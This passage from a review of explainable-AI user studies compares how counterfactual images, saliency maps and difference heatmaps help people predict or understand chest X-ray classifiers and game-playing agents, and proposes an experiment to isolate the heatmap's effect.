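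Confidence is also a poor measure of whether someone has understood the explanation. One radiologist suspected that the classifier sometimes detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from the chest tube used to treat it. If a patient has both, the prediction is correct but made for a bad reason, so a radiologist could reasonably rate their confidence in it high and the classifier's reasoning low. Cohen and colleagues asked separately whether the classifier used the correct feature, but the answers depend on what radiologists expect, and nobody tested what the classifier actually used.

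### Predicting a classifier's diagnosis

The user study in *GANterfactual* tested whether people could predict a classifier's output. It divided 118 people, only eight of whom had healthcare experience, into three groups. One group saw counterfactual chest X-rays, another saw maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and the third saw maps from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour and highlights the most important patches of the image.

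Each participant predicted whether the classifier would report pneumonia on each of 12 X-rays. The classifier was wrong on half of them, so participants could not predict its answers just by diagnosing the X-rays correctly. A slider gradually turned the original X-ray into the counterfactual or laid the saliency map over the original. In a pilot study, people had tended to assume that the classifier reasoned as they did, so the final study asked participants to give their own diagnosis first.

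The table uses Cohen's $d$ to show how much better the counterfactual group did. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and a value of 0.8 is usually considered large.

| Measure | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Correct description of the classifier | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
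| Confidence in their predictions | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | Not significant |

The increase in confidence came only from correct predictions, so this group's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy. The LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did, although it was much worse at predicting what the classifier would do.

The advantage in predicting the diagnosis is probably exaggerated, because the counterfactual reveals the classifier's answer. It should show clearer lungs if the classifier reports pneumonia and cloudier lungs if it reports healthy ones. A participant who knows that pneumonia clouds the lungs can work out the answer from the direction of the change. Participants also learned the classifier's answer after each prediction, so they could learn this rule as they went. The saliency maps did not show a direction,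 because the study had removed their negative values.

A difference heatmap that shows only the size of each change would not show its direction either. The study did not include one, so its results support showing people the counterfactual image but not the heatmap alone.

The scores for describing the classifier have another weakness. Participants earned points for mentioning cloudiness because the pneumonia images in the training data all showed cloudy lungs, but the study did not test whether the classifier used it. If the classifier had relied on something else, such as a text marker, a participant who worked this out would have scored zero.

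### Understanding an agent's strategy

Huber and colleagues tested counterfactuals on a harder task than finding an object an agent cannot see. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One learned to chase blue ghosts, another to eat power pills, and the third to survive by avoiding ghosts. Participants saw five frames for each agent and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy.

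One group saw only the original frames, another also saw counterfactuals from Olson's method, and a third saw counterfactuals from the new method, which uses a StarGAN. The groups averaged 0.80, 1.18 and 1.65 out of 3 points. The third group scored significantly higher than the first (p = 0.001) and the second (p = 0.038), although the new method's counterfactuals produced the requested action only 46% to 59% of the time.

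Although some groups understood the agents better, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose which agent would survive longer or score more points. To judge the score, people need to know that eating blue ghosts earns a lot of points, as well as that an agent chases them.

People were also less satisfied when they had counterfactuals. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who saw only the original frames gave an average rating of 3.77 after the first task, compared with 3.20 for Olson's method. For the new method, the paper tested only whether satisfaction was higher than with no counterfactuals, and the result (p = 0.996) suggests that it was lower. Some participants complained about visual artifacts.

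The groups may not have been fully comparable. Each started with 30 people, but the team excluded seven from the group that saw the new method, two from the group that saw Olson's and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual, which could not apply to the last group. The people left in the new method's group may therefore have been more careful than average.

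### Doctors' opinions of the images

Some evaluations ask doctors whether an explanation makes medical sense. In a June 2021 preprint of their paper, Singla and colleagues report that an experienced radiology resident corroborated what their counterfactuals showed for enlarged hearts and effusions. For *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues asked radiologists to judge how relevant their chest X-ray counterfactuals were. Ophthalmologists played a similar role when they graded retinal counterfactuals for Ilanchezian and colleagues in 2025. In each case, a doctor's approval shows that an edit looks medically plausible, but not that the doctor can tell from it how the classifier works.

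A heatmap does not necessarily make doctors trust a model more. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, 26 medical experts judged Grad-CAM and LIME maps, without counterfactuals. Most preferred Grad-CAM, but they wanted to know why the marked areas mattered, and they were neutral on whether the maps had increased their trust.

### Where the studies agree

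The table compares the four studies that measured people's responses to counterfactual images against an alternative.

| Study | People | Difference heatmap? | Compared with | Understanding | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 60 non-experts | Yes, beside the counterfactual | Video; real frames | 90% found the faulty agent, up from 57% | Everyone found the explanations useful |
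| Cohen and colleagues | 2 radiologists | Yes, beside the animation | Three saliency maps | Not tested directly | Slightly more confident in correct predictions |
| *GANterfactual* | 118, mostly non-experts | No | LRP and LIME | Much better predictions | More satisfied and more confident |
| Huber and colleagues | 81 online participants | No | Original frames; Olson's method | 1.65 points out of 3, against 0.80 | No more satisfied |

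Good counterfactual images improved understanding in all three studies that tested this. The tasks were fairly simple, and most participants were not experts. The only study of radiologists found no clear improvement in their ability to recognise errors, but it had just two readers, which may be too few to detect an improvement.

The results for satisfaction differ, partly because the studies made different comparisons. People in *GANterfactual* preferred counterfactuals to saliency maps, which can be hard to interpret, while people in the Pacman study compared an extra, sometimes flawed picture with no extra picture. The X-ray counterfactuals in *GANterfactual* also made large, obvious changes, which may suit non-experts better than experts, according to the paper.

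People's satisfaction with explanations can also be a misleading guide to whether the explanations help. All 60 participants in the Space Invaders study said the explanations were useful, including the 30 who saw real frames. In that group, fewer people identified the faulty agent after seeing the explanations than before. A developer who had asked only for opinions would have thought both kinds of counterfactual worked.

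### Testing the heatmap by itself

None of these four studies separates the effect of the difference heatmap from that of the counterfactual image. Two always showed them together, and two had no heatmap. To separate the effects, researchers would need to show the same original images to four groups, one with nothing added, one with the heatmap, one with the counterfactual, and one with both. If the group with both does no better than the group with only the counterfactual, the heatmap adds nothing to the counterfactual.

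The heatmap could also make people worse at judging the model by drawing their attention to a large change that had no effect on its output. They might have ignored that change if they had seen only the two images. A good test would include image pairs in which the brightest change in the heatmap is irrelevant to the output. Researchers could find such pairs by restoring the original pixels in that area of the counterfactual and confirming that the output hardly changes. They could then ask participants to predict the model's output for the restored image. Participants who expect it to change back have wrongly assumed that the model relied on the generator's edit in that area.
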